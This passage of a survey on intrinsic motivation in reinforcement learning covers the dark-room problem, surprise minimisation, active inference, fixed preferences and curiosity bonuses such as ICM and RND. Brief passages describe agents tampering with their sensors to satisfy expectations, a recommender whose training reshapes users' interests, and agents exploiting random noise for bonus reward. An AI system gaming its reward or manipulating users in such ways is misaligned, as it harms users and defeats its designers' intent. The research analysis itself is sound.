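where H is the entropy it reached. If the random agent's entropy is 100, an episode of minimising that ends at 90 scores 0.1, and an episode of maximising that ends at 150 scores 0.5. The agent comes to favour the direction with the higher score, while still trying the other one occasionally. The idea is that a random agent can't control its surroundings, so a large departure from its entropy in either direction is a sign of control.

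Two small grid worlds show why an agent needs to choose between minimising and maximising surprise. In a maze where nothing moves, the surprise-minimising agent stood still, which is the dark-room problem, while the surprise-maximising agent explored and found the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimising agent caught them because each catch left one fewer moving thing, while the maximising agent avoided them. The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris. It also chose to minimise surprise on a large butterfly map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies.

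On a small map, though, the adaptive agent chose to maximise surprise and avoided the butterflies. Even a random agent catches most of them there, so catching the rest changes the entropy no more than leaving them alone. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the adaptive agent avoided them when they were dense and caught nearly all of them when they were sparse. The agent's score measures how much it can change its surroundings, and whether this helps depends on the task. In simplified versions of the Atari games Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the game score reached about the same entropy as a random one, so entropy did not indicate how well an agent played.

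A more recent test is less favourable to surprise minimisation. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, ran SMiRL 15 times in small versions of the two grid worlds. At its best, SMiRL reached the maze exit in about 1 per cent of episodes. RND, a curiosity method with no mechanism for choosing a direction, reached it every time at its best. RND also did better in the butterfly world, which was supposed to suit SMiRL, catching 3.26 butterflies per episode compared with 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for a random walker. The butterfly agents trained for only 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the earlier study, so SMiRL might have improved with more training.

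Late in training, every agent that relied on an intrinsic reward largely stopped reaching the exit, while agents trained on the task reward still reached it in 14 of 15 runs. The success rate of Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method fell from 79 to 4 per cent. They expected this decline because a fully explored maze has nothing new for the agent to find.

### Waiting for a predator

Real animals sometimes reduce surprise by waiting. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, had mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28 per cent of runs, while a standard reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated copy of the arena never paused there.

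Han and colleagues added a SMiRL-style penalty to test whether it would make the agent more cautious, but the agent still didn't wait. They think this is because the penalty treats all surprising changes alike, so it also discourages an agent from moving from a dangerous place to a safe one. A different agent waited in about 32 per cent of runs. It received a penalty for entering states where its possible actions differed widely in expected value, and its training also exaggerated how bad it was to be caught.

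The negative result for SMiRL is weak evidence against it because Han and colleagues replaced SMiRL's density with the prediction error of the agent's world model, which is a different quantity. Their printed formula also has the opposite sign to SMiRL's, so it would reward surprise if they applied it as written, although they describe it as a penalty.

### Small worlds and other people

In all these simulations, the designers decided which refuges existed and could remove any they noticed. None of the agents could cover its own camera or reprogram its inputs, as Ring and Orseau's imagined agents could with the delusion box. SMiRL also clears its record at the end of each episode, which in the video games came after 500 steps. Berseth and colleagues leave surprise minimisation over longer periods to future work, so these results don't show what such an agent would do after months in one building.

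The moving things in these worlds were blocks, monsters and butterflies, and removing them did no harm. In a home or a city, much of the unpredictable input comes from people, and an agent could reduce it by avoiding them or by making them behave more regularly.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender in which the second possibility can arise, although it is trained only to predict clicks. At each step, it chooses which type of article to show a user first. The simulation assumes that seeing a topic increases a user's interest in it, and that users who dislike what they see visit less often. They compared ordinary training with the outer loop described earlier, which repeatedly copies the most accurate of several learners. The outer loop produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one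 type of user was left. Among learners less than 60 per cent accurate, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly capable learners exploited the effect.

The simulation has these effects on users built in, so it can't show how much real news feeds change their readers. It does isolate the influence of the training method, since both versions had the same measure of success.

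Learners can also pick up such strategies without an outer loop. In the game mentioned earlier, an agent that values only its immediate reward chooses whether to cooperate with its later self. Defecting always gives half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, and in 3 of 5 runs the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. This happens because an agent tends to repeat its last action. Most of its defections therefore follow a defection and get −½, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and gets 0, so its estimates wrongly favour cooperating.

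To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its world easier, another would get the benefit. This largely worked in the small tests but failed in the news recommender.

### A vehicle that moves or stands still

Baltieri and Buckley approach the dark room through active inference, in which an agent reduces prediction errors both by revising its beliefs and by acting. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, had already simulated a simple vehicle of this kind, with two light sensors and two wheels. It expects each wheel to turn at a speed equal to the brightness on the opposite side. Leaving out some terms that don't affect its behaviour, the quantity it minimises for each wheel is

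F = ½ [ a(light sensed − light believed)² + b(speed sensed − speed believed)² + c(speed believed − light believed)² ]

where the light is that on the opposite side. The weights a, b and c express how much confidence the vehicle has in its light sensors, its wheel sensors and its expectation.

When a is large, c is smaller and b is smallest, the vehicle relies on its light sensors, predicts the matching wheel speed and adjusts its wheels to that speed. It drives towards the light and speeds up as it gets close. It takes about 2 seconds to reach the lamp, but its prediction errors are near their minimum within 0.1 seconds because it has no expectation about how bright its surroundings should be. By the same equation, it would sit still in complete darkness with almost no error.

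With b large and c small, the vehicle relies on its wheel sensors instead. They register no movement, so it infers that it should not be moving and stays still. Its prediction error is also low, in the same world and with a lamp nearby.

The vehicle that drives to the light starts with a false belief about its wheel speed and acts until the belief is true, whereas the one that stands still has an accurate belief about its speed from the start. This difference is relevant to Baltieri and Buckley's later study of the dark room, in which they argue that the paradox comes from assuming that an agent's model should be accurate.

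## Fixed preferences as an alternative to curiosity

Fixed preferences are expectations about its inputs that an agent acts to fulfil and does not revise when they fail. Baltieri and Buckley's light-seeking vehicle, for example, drives because it expects to be driving. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem applies the same idea to animals. A creature that expects food, warmth and a changing scene can reduce its surprise by leaving the dark, so it doesn't need a separate drive to explore.

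### The same room under different models

Friston and colleagues express the reply using two quantities: H(s), the entropy of the sensory input s, which depends only on the input, and H(s | m), the average surprise of that input to an agent with the model m. H(s | m) equals H(s) plus the divergence of the model from the input, by the same rule that Mazor and colleagues state for expected loss. A dark room guarantees a low H(s), but Friston's theory concerns H(s | m), which can still be high because the model can diverge from the input.

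The table compares the agent that always expects a 1 nine times in ten with one that has the opposite expectation.

| Room | Entropy of the input | Average surprise if the agent expects 1s | Average surprise if the agent expects 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Static room | 1 bit | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Workshop, coin favours 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| Workshop, coin favours 0 | 0.47 bits | 3.00 | 0.47 |

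The agent that expects 1s prefers watching static to staying in the dark, while the agent that expects 0s stays in the dark because its average is at least 0.47 bits in every other room.

Friston gives troglophiles as a real example of the second kind of animal. They have evolved to live in caves, so a dark place holds few surprises for them. He compares a person in a dark place to someone who arrives at a football match and finds the ground empty. The scene has little entropy, but it remains surprising until the visitor works out that they have come a day early.

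An expectation that gets an agent out of the dark room doesn't necessarily lead it anywhere interesting. Suppose the world had a fourth room that always showed 1. The agent that expects 1s would average 0.15 bits of surprise there, less than in the workshop, so it would settle in a room as monotonous as the dark one.

Suppose the designer instead makes the agent expect variety, with each digit differing from the last with a probability of 0.9. The agent's average surprise is then 3.32 bits per step in the dark room and 1.74 in the static room. In the workshop it is 2.75, whichever coin is in use, because only 18 per cent of the digits differ from the one before. The agent therefore stays in the static room. Its surprise would be even lower in a room that alternated strictly between 0 and 1, where there is nothing to learn once it has noticed the pattern.

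### Expectations that resist the evidence

These calculations assume that the agent learns nothing from the dark room. Suppose instead that it starts as if it had already seen ten digits, nine of them 1s, and updates its counts with each new digit. After eight 0s in the dark room, it gives another 0 a probability of 9/18, so the surprise has fallen from 3.32 bits to 1. After a hundred 0s, the surprise is 0.12 bits, and the agent no longer has a reason to leave. If it had started as if it had seen a thousand digits, 900 of them 1s, it would need 800 0s to reach even odds.

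Theorists of predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain works by minimising prediction error, call this firmness "precision". Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) use it in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* to describe a range of agents. At one extreme, a malleable agent learns what its rigid environment is like, while at the other, a rigid agent changes a compliant environment until it fits the agent. Most cases lie in between, as when people in a hurry cut the corner of a park path and wear a track that then attracts others.

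An animal needs some expectations that don't change with experience, such as the expectation of a healthy body temperature. People function best at around 37 °C, so a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C should be very surprising. At 41 °C, the body can reduce the surprise by sweating or moving into the shade. If a person's body came to expect 41 °C during a fever, it would lose the reason to cool down.

Fixed expectations also address the objection that an agent lying in the dark can predict its own hunger. If the agent has a fixed expectation of a full stomach, hunger keeps producing error even when the agent predicted it. But the agent then needs two expectations about its stomach, a forecast that it updates with evidence and a preference that stays fixed.

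In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims asks why prediction errors don't revise a fixed preference. If the brain represents the body's needs in its model, those representations should update after an error like everything else in the model. If metabolism fixes the needs, we still need to explain how metabolism takes part in the brain's calculations. An animal also cannot learn all of its preferences from its surroundings. Every species in a cave encounters the same regularities, so one species' particular liking for the dark must be innate.

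Sims considers an answer from the free-energy principle, which treats evolution as a kind of learning. On this view, each generation updates the species' model, so selection can revise a preference that the individual animal cannot.

### Could such expectations explain any behaviour?

To support their charge of triviality, Sun and Firestone point out that the same reasoning would imply that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, make a related criticism of predictive processing as a whole. They call it a universal modelling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, and think it is a computational framework rather than a unifying theory.

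In the 2012 dialogue, Friston argues in defence that selection narrows the choice of model. For a given environment, only one model has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a robot's designer would pick that one. Clark, as the philosopher, objects that this assumes the agent has a job to do and a period over which to average free energy. Many species share a woodland, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be the optimal inhabitant.

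The three rooms support Clark's view, because the model with the lowest average surprise in them gives 0 a probability of 1 and stays in the dark. Selection for low surprise alone would therefore produce the agent that Friston wants to exclude. In nature, that agent starves or leaves no offspring. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, notes that evolution requires organisms to reproduce as well as to exist, and that the free-energy principle explains very little about reproduction.

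Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark give the most direct answer to Sun and Firestone in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They argue that an agent's expectations have to be optimistic, but within limits set by experience. An animal in a famine still expects adequate blood sugar, and the mismatch makes it forage. Patients who confidently expect a placebo to relieve their pain get more relief, but those who expect too much are disappointed and less confident the next time.

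On this account, no sharp line divides goals from beliefs. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may try to live up to that image. If she discovers that she isn't that good, she revises the image, and what was a goal has become a belief. Hunger strikers can temporarily give more precision to a political ideal than to signals from their stomachs. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the agent learns when to act on an expectation and when to give it up, so the theorist doesn't have to specify this case by case.

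They also insist that the theory is testable. Once a researcher has specified an organism's body, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but it would need a list of a person's initial expectations that nobody has. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, complain that the replies to their article claim testability without naming any result that should raise or lower confidence in the theory. (The other reply, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argues that minimising error over the long term produces curiosity by itself.)

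Sun and Firestone also propose a variant of the dark room, the "Homeostatic Room", which has an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body requires. It meets every bodily expectation, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. A defender of the theory can add optimistic expectations, such as seeing friends or going on hikes. But which expectations count as optimistic depends on what the person wants, and the theory was supposed to do without wants. An ascetic, for example, would be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation.

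Pessimistic predictions are harder still for the theory to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out might ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drove agents to make them come true, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now share the prediction, would encourage it. People who foresee a stock-market crash do not generally try to cause one either. A defender could say that the real prediction is "I'll drink too much or I'll prevent it", but then the theory would need a rule for choosing between the two outcomes.

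### Do predictions supply desires?

Klein argues that predictive processing has too few parts to explain motivation, and that the dark room is only the most vivid example. Klein (2020) writes in *Predictive Processing* that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". In the earlier paper, Klein concludes that the proposed solutions either don't fit how creatures behave or require intractable amounts of computation.

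Klein adds a problem of speed. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain has to try one guess after another, and an animal facing a lion doesn't have time for many guesses. If the signal is detailed enough to settle the matter at once, it could have described the elephant directly, so sending a prediction first saved nothing.

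The deeper difficulty is explaining when an agent should revise its predictions. On the predictive account, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking and then makes the prediction true. They could also remove the error by dropping the prediction, which is often easier than finding water. To explain why they drink instead, the theory has to treat the prediction as fixed, but the person ought to revise it if they learn that the water is contaminated.

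Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), trace this argument to another paper by Klein and describe what a repair would involve. The prediction could include exceptions, as in "when I am thirsty I drink water, unless it is contaminated", but it would also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and every other situation the creature might meet. Sun and Firestone remark that nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast. Ordinary psychology explains the case more simply, because the thirsty person keeps their beliefs about everything else and changes what they want.

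Sims's "positive problem" about play and exploration comes from the same gap between what is probable and what is valuable. Sims quotes an example from two critics, Gershman and Daw, about whether someone who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a surprise. Sims answers that a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources would outweigh her experience of poverty. That seems right, but Sims also observes that the deeper such expectations are, the more they look like statements of what is useful rather than estimates of what is likely.

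Junker and colleagues think that newer models have already accepted this. These models store beliefs about how the world works in one set of tables and preferred outcomes in another. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue learns to expect blue and still prefers red. They call such an agent Humean, after the philosophical view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The agent can also predict a night of heavy drinking and try to prevent it, which removes the problem with pessimism. The drawback is that prediction no longer explains everything by itself, because the explanation also needs the agent's preferences.

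The same concession appears in the latest exchange about the dark room. Godfrey-Smith (2024) takes the dark-room objection to show that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise. In a 2026 review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lars-Gunnar Lundh answers that the human model includes preferences for light over darkness and for looking around, so a person who enters a dark room turns on the lights.

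This answers the objection to the mathematics, but it relies on preferences, and Lundh says elsewhere in the review that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. Godfrey-Smith's conclusion is true of anything with such preferences, even if a theorist writes them as probabilities.

### How people react to monotony

Some experiments have put people in something close to a dark room. *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) describes one at McGill University in the early 1950s, in which volunteers stayed in an isolated cubicle and wore equipment that restricted what they could see and touch. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that some students gave up after one day despite a $20 wage, while others lasted six days with short breaks for food.

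Many of the students began to hallucinate. One saw a giant set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hitting his arm. The visions stopped when the students left the cell, but headaches and trouble with studying and handwriting could last a day. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, also lists impaired thinking, childish emotional responses and changes in brain waves.

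Much shorter periods can be unpleasant too. In *Just Think*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes and gave them a button that delivered an electric shock. All 42 participants in the main comparison had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid it. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

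These results support the premise that people dislike monotony, for reasons beyond bodily needs. The McGill students had food and were earning money, so their cubicle was a crude version of the Homeostatic Room, yet some of them walked out. But others stayed for six days, and more than half of the participants in the shock experiment never pressed the button. The McGill volunteers were also confined and alone, so monotony may not have been the only reason some of them left.

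The experiments can't show why people dislike monotony. People would leave the cubicle if they had a fixed expectation of varied input, a desire for information, or a dislike of boredom. The shocks are slight evidence against a desire for information, because the participants already knew what the shock felt like. Some may still have wanted to check whether it was as bad as they remembered. An advocate of surprise minimisation can explain all of this by adding the right expectation afterwards, and Sun and Firestone object to that move.

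### Choosing preferences for a machine

Whatever evolution has done for people, an artificial agent has only the fixed preferences that its designer or its training gives it. Writing them down is the same task as specifying a reward. Suppose that a designer's reward gives each possible observation o a number r(o), and that there are finitely many observations. The designer can turn these numbers into expectations by setting

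p(o) = 2^r(o) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^r(o) over all observations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of o is then log₂ Z − r(o). Since log₂ Z never changes, an agent that minimises total surprise under p makes the same choices as one that maximises total reward, provided that it can't alter how many steps it lives for.

If a 1 earns one point and a 0 earns nothing, Z is 3, so the preferred probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓. The surprisals are 0.585 and 1.585 bits, which differ by one bit, just as the rewards differ by one point. The conversion also works in reverse. The agent that expects a 1 nine times in ten acts like an agent that earns 3.17 points more for a 1 than for a 0.

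Fixed preferences can therefore fail in the same familiar ways as rewards. An agent that expects to see 1s can meet that expectation by tampering with its sensor, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does with the delusion box. A cleaning robot that always expects to see clean floors could clean them or keep its camera pointed at a floor that is already clean.

Letting the agent learn its own preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021) in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a diner who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that spaghetti is their favourite and eats it for the rest of their life. By the same rule, an agent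 that spent its first weeks in the dark room would learn to prefer the dark.

Demonstrations are more promising. Berseth and colleagues used recordings of walking to improve the humanoid's gait without describing a good gait in numbers. But someone still had to decide that the humanoid should walk, and choose recordings that showed it. The designer also has to decide how easily the agent's preferences can change after the demonstrations. If they change too easily, the agent will adapt to whatever it encounters, including a dark room. But a robot that fetches water will keep fetching it after the well is contaminated if its preferences can't change at all.

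An agent can have a well-chosen preference and still not know where to find what it prefers. Suppose an agent expects 1s but doesn't know which coin the workshop uses. It predicts an average surprise of 1.74 bits on its first visit there, the same as in the static room. If it looks only one step ahead, it has no reason to try the workshop, even though it has an even chance of averaging 0.47 bits there from then on.

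## Rewarding prediction error and novelty

A curiosity reward would give that agent a reason to try the workshop. In the simplest design, one part of the agent learns to predict, and another chooses actions and earns reward wherever the first predicts badly. This gets the agent out of the dark room, but it may then spend the rest of its time watching static, which it can never learn to predict.

### Opposing the predictor and the controller

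In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) gave the agent two neural networks. The world model M predicts the next input from the current input and action, and the controller C chooses the actions. Training adjusts M to lower its prediction error, while C receives that same error as its reward. Schmidhuber (2019) later summarized this as "The loss of M is the gain of C" in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*.

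The dark room attracts an agent that uses one objective for both learning and acting. Schmidhuber's design separates the two. The model, M, is trained only to predict accurately, while the controller, C, chooses where the agent goes and gets no reward for accuracy. If M can't yet predict what the dark room shows, C gets a little reward there at first. That reward soon disappears as M learns, so C leaves, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

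The division between C and M also keeps the agent from earning reward by making errors on purpose. A single network rewarded for its own errors could stay in the dark and predict 1s. C doesn't make the predictions, so it has to find inputs that M actually gets wrong.

Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, points out that the original design optimistically assumed that M will improve wherever its error is high. C then leads M to things it can't predict yet but can learn to, whereas if the assumption is false, C keeps returning forever to something M can't learn to predict.

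### Counting visits

Most engineers took up curiosity for a practical reason that has little to do with dark rooms. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that starts with random moves rarely finds enough of them to learn from. The usual remedy is to add a bonus to the task reward, multiplied by a weight β that sets how much exploration counts:

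total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited the current state s. With the square root, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

This bonus works quite well in the three rooms. Suppose each combination of room and digit is a state, and the agent always picks the room with the highest expected bonus. After N visits to a room, a digit with probability p has come up about pN times, so the expected bonus is the sum of √p over the room's digits, divided by √N. That is 1/√N in the dark room, 1.41/√N in the static room and, once the agent knows the coin, 1.26/√N in the workshop. The agent evens these out by spending about 22 per cent of its time in the dark room, 43 per cent in the static room and 35 per cent in the workshop. It mildly favours noise, but it never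 settles in one room, and all three bonuses shrink towards zero.

Counting fails when observations are large. If the static room showed 30 coin tosses at once, it could produce more than a billion different pictures. Almost every visit would show the agent a new one and earn the full bonus of 1. Camera images cause the same problem even without static, because an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

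Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016. They fit a density model to the images the agent saw and calculated a count from how much the model's estimate changed after each new image. A state can therefore have a positive count even if the agent has only seen similar ones. With a bonus based on this count, their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

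### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

A prediction-error bonus on raw images has a different weakness. An agent watching leaves in the wind can never predict the position of each leaf, so it will always find them interesting. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to make the agent ignore such things. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three networks:

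1. An encoder φ turns the state s, made up of four small grey images, into 288 numbers, φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them.
3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and aₜ and produces a prediction φ̂(sₜ₊₁) of the next encoding.

The bonus is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The inverse model makes the encoder selective. Leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from collapsing to a constant.

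Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room Doom maze where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learner never found it, while the ICM agent learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, probably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. When they replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise, ICM still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

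In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It went no further because crossing the next pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Pathak and colleagues then moved the trained agent to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. The agent had met an obstacle it couldn't pass and could already predict everything before it, so its bonus dropped almost to zero and its skills decayed.

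In a much larger test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using ICM's type of encoder outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents using an encoder with random, untrained weights did so in 70 per cent. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks them out, so a curious agent keeps playing and collects points. Burda and colleagues suggest that the results reflect game design, since designers lead players on by showing them new things. The results are therefore weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to be explored.

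### Random Network Distillation

Later that year, much of the same team proposed a simpler bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They start by separating four causes of prediction error, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: the predictor has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks information or is too simple, or training fails to find the best predictor.

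Random Network Distillation (RND) is designed to avoid the second and third causes. It uses a target network f, which starts with random weights and never changes, and a predictor network f̂. Both take the observation x that the agent has just received and return a list of numbers. Training adjusts the predictor to match the target on the observations the agent has met, and the bonus is the remaining mismatch:

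bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor matches them well on familiar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus works like a rough visit count that also covers similar observations. The predictor also doesn't have to predict what will happen next. When a coin is tossed, for example, it receives the result and only has to predict the target's output for that result.

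Burda and colleagues compared RND with an agent that had no bonus and with one that had a next-frame bonus. The latter predicts the same random features, but for the next frame, from the current frame and the action. These are the average final scores on six Atari games with rare rewards:

| Game | No bonus | Next-frame bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
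| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND's score on Montezuma's Revenge was a record at the time for an agent without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. But RND made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and none of the agents scored any points in Pitfall!. RND is also poor at long-term planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and the player has to save two keys for the last two doors. Opening the nearer doors gives an immediate reward, so the agent nearly always uses its keys too early.

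RND's bonus also depends on details unrelated to novelty. The target can't adapt to its inputs, so Burda and colleagues had to rescale the images carefully to keep it from giving nearly the same output for all of them. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this sensitivity to the initial network as one of two serious drawbacks. The other is that the bonus disappears over time as the predictor learns to match the target in general.

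Researchers still used ICM and RND in 2025 and 2026, often as baselines. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) lists both among the main intrinsic rewards and notes that results with such rewards depend strongly on implementation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares its method with RND and Schmidhuber's original reward.

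### The bonus in the three rooms

An agent that receives its surprisal as a reward gets nothing in the dark room, so the best room for the surprise-minimising agent is the worst for this one. The static room and the workshop each give 1 bit of reward on the first visit, so the agent has no preference between them.

If the agent tries the workshop first, the expected reward for the next toss there falls to 0.680 bits. The agent then moves to the static room and never returns, because no toss in the workshop can have an expected surprisal above 1 bit. A longer planning horizon doesn't change this. Over 100 steps, the static room yields 100 bits, while the workshop yields at most 47.9 on average, including the extra surprisal from learning the coin's bias.

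| Room | Pay on the first visit | Pay once the agent knows the coin | Long-run choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Static room | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| Workshop | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | No |

The agent therefore makes at most one visit to the only room where it could learn anything. The bonus rewards reducible and irreducible uncertainty equally, and the irreducible kind remains however much the agent learns. Burda and colleagues make the general point that even an agent with a perfect model "will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy".

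This doesn't require true randomness. A room that displayed the binary digits of π would be completely predictable in principle, but an ordinary neural network would never find the rule, so the room would look like static to the agent.

### The noisy TV

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent can't stop watching a screen of white noise. Schmidhuber recognized the underlying weakness from the start, warning in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that in a partly random world the controller would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

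Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in the games from their large-scale study, so they built a test for it. The agent starts in the first room of a nine-room 3D maze and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the ninth, which is the furthest away. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but it typically learned to reach it every time when given a prediction-error bonus.

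They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower with both an ICM-style encoder and a random one. They report learning curves but not success rates. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, so the TV was not always a permanent trap. Unlike the agent in the three rooms, these agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the TV.

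Researchers added the TV deliberately, but a similar trap arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The Atari emulator sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway therefore couldn't predict whether its next action would take it into the next room. In the RND paper, the agent with the next-frame bonus learned to exploit this noise by moving back and forth between two rooms, which explains much of its score of 400. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

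Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish noise that is already present, such as a flickering wall, from noise that an agent triggers by its own action. They tested both in a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the other, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The existing methods generally did worse with noise, especially when the agent could trigger it, probably because an agent has to walk to the wall and stay near it to keep seeing the pixels, but can bring up a new photograph anywhere.

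### People and random novelty

People seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues asked participants to search for rewards in an environment with many states. One region was highly random and contained no rewards. Participants who were optimistic about finding a better reward than they already had kept returning to the random region.

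Hope of a reward partly explains this. Less optimistic participants were less attracted to the region, but some attraction remained even among people who had no prospect of finding a better reward.

The researchers also asked which intrinsic reward would produce such behaviour. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compared 21 people with simulated agents, 500 for each of three rewards: novelty, surprise and information gain. An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in the random region once it has learned how the region works, but agents that seek surprise or novelty do not, and neither did the participants. In both the 2023 version and the 2025 study, novelty explained people's choices better than surprise or information gain did.

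One would expect that behaviour from something like a visit count. If random moves scatter a person's visits over many states, each state stays fairly new, even though the person already knows that the next state will be random. But novelty was only the best of the explanations the study compared. People don't seem to rely on novelty alone. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people also tracked how much they were learning.

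In the dark-room debate, this result poses a difficulty for the view that people explore only to improve their predictions, because the participants returned to a place where there was little left to learn.

### Three partial repairs

ICM tries to avoid rewarding unpredictable noise by predicting only features that help identify the agent's own actions. This fails if the agent has a remote control that puts a new random picture on a TV. The inverse model needs information from the screen to tell whether the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent the picture, which produces prediction error again because it is random.

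Even noise outside the agent's control can impair ICM's exploration. *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) tested ICM with a small square of random pixels in the agent's view regardless of its actions, and exploration became much worse. This contradicts the perfect score that Pathak and colleagues reported with 40 per cent of the image covered in noise. One possible reason is that training doesn't reward the encoder for representing noise but doesn't strongly penalize it for doing so, so the outcome may depend on the details of training.

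The filter can also remove things worth learning. Suppose the agent in the three rooms can see which room it is in. The room is then enough to identify its action, so the encoder can drop the digits. The agent gets no reward in the static room, as intended, but it also gets none in the workshop, because it doesn't control that coin either, and so it would never learn which coin is in use.

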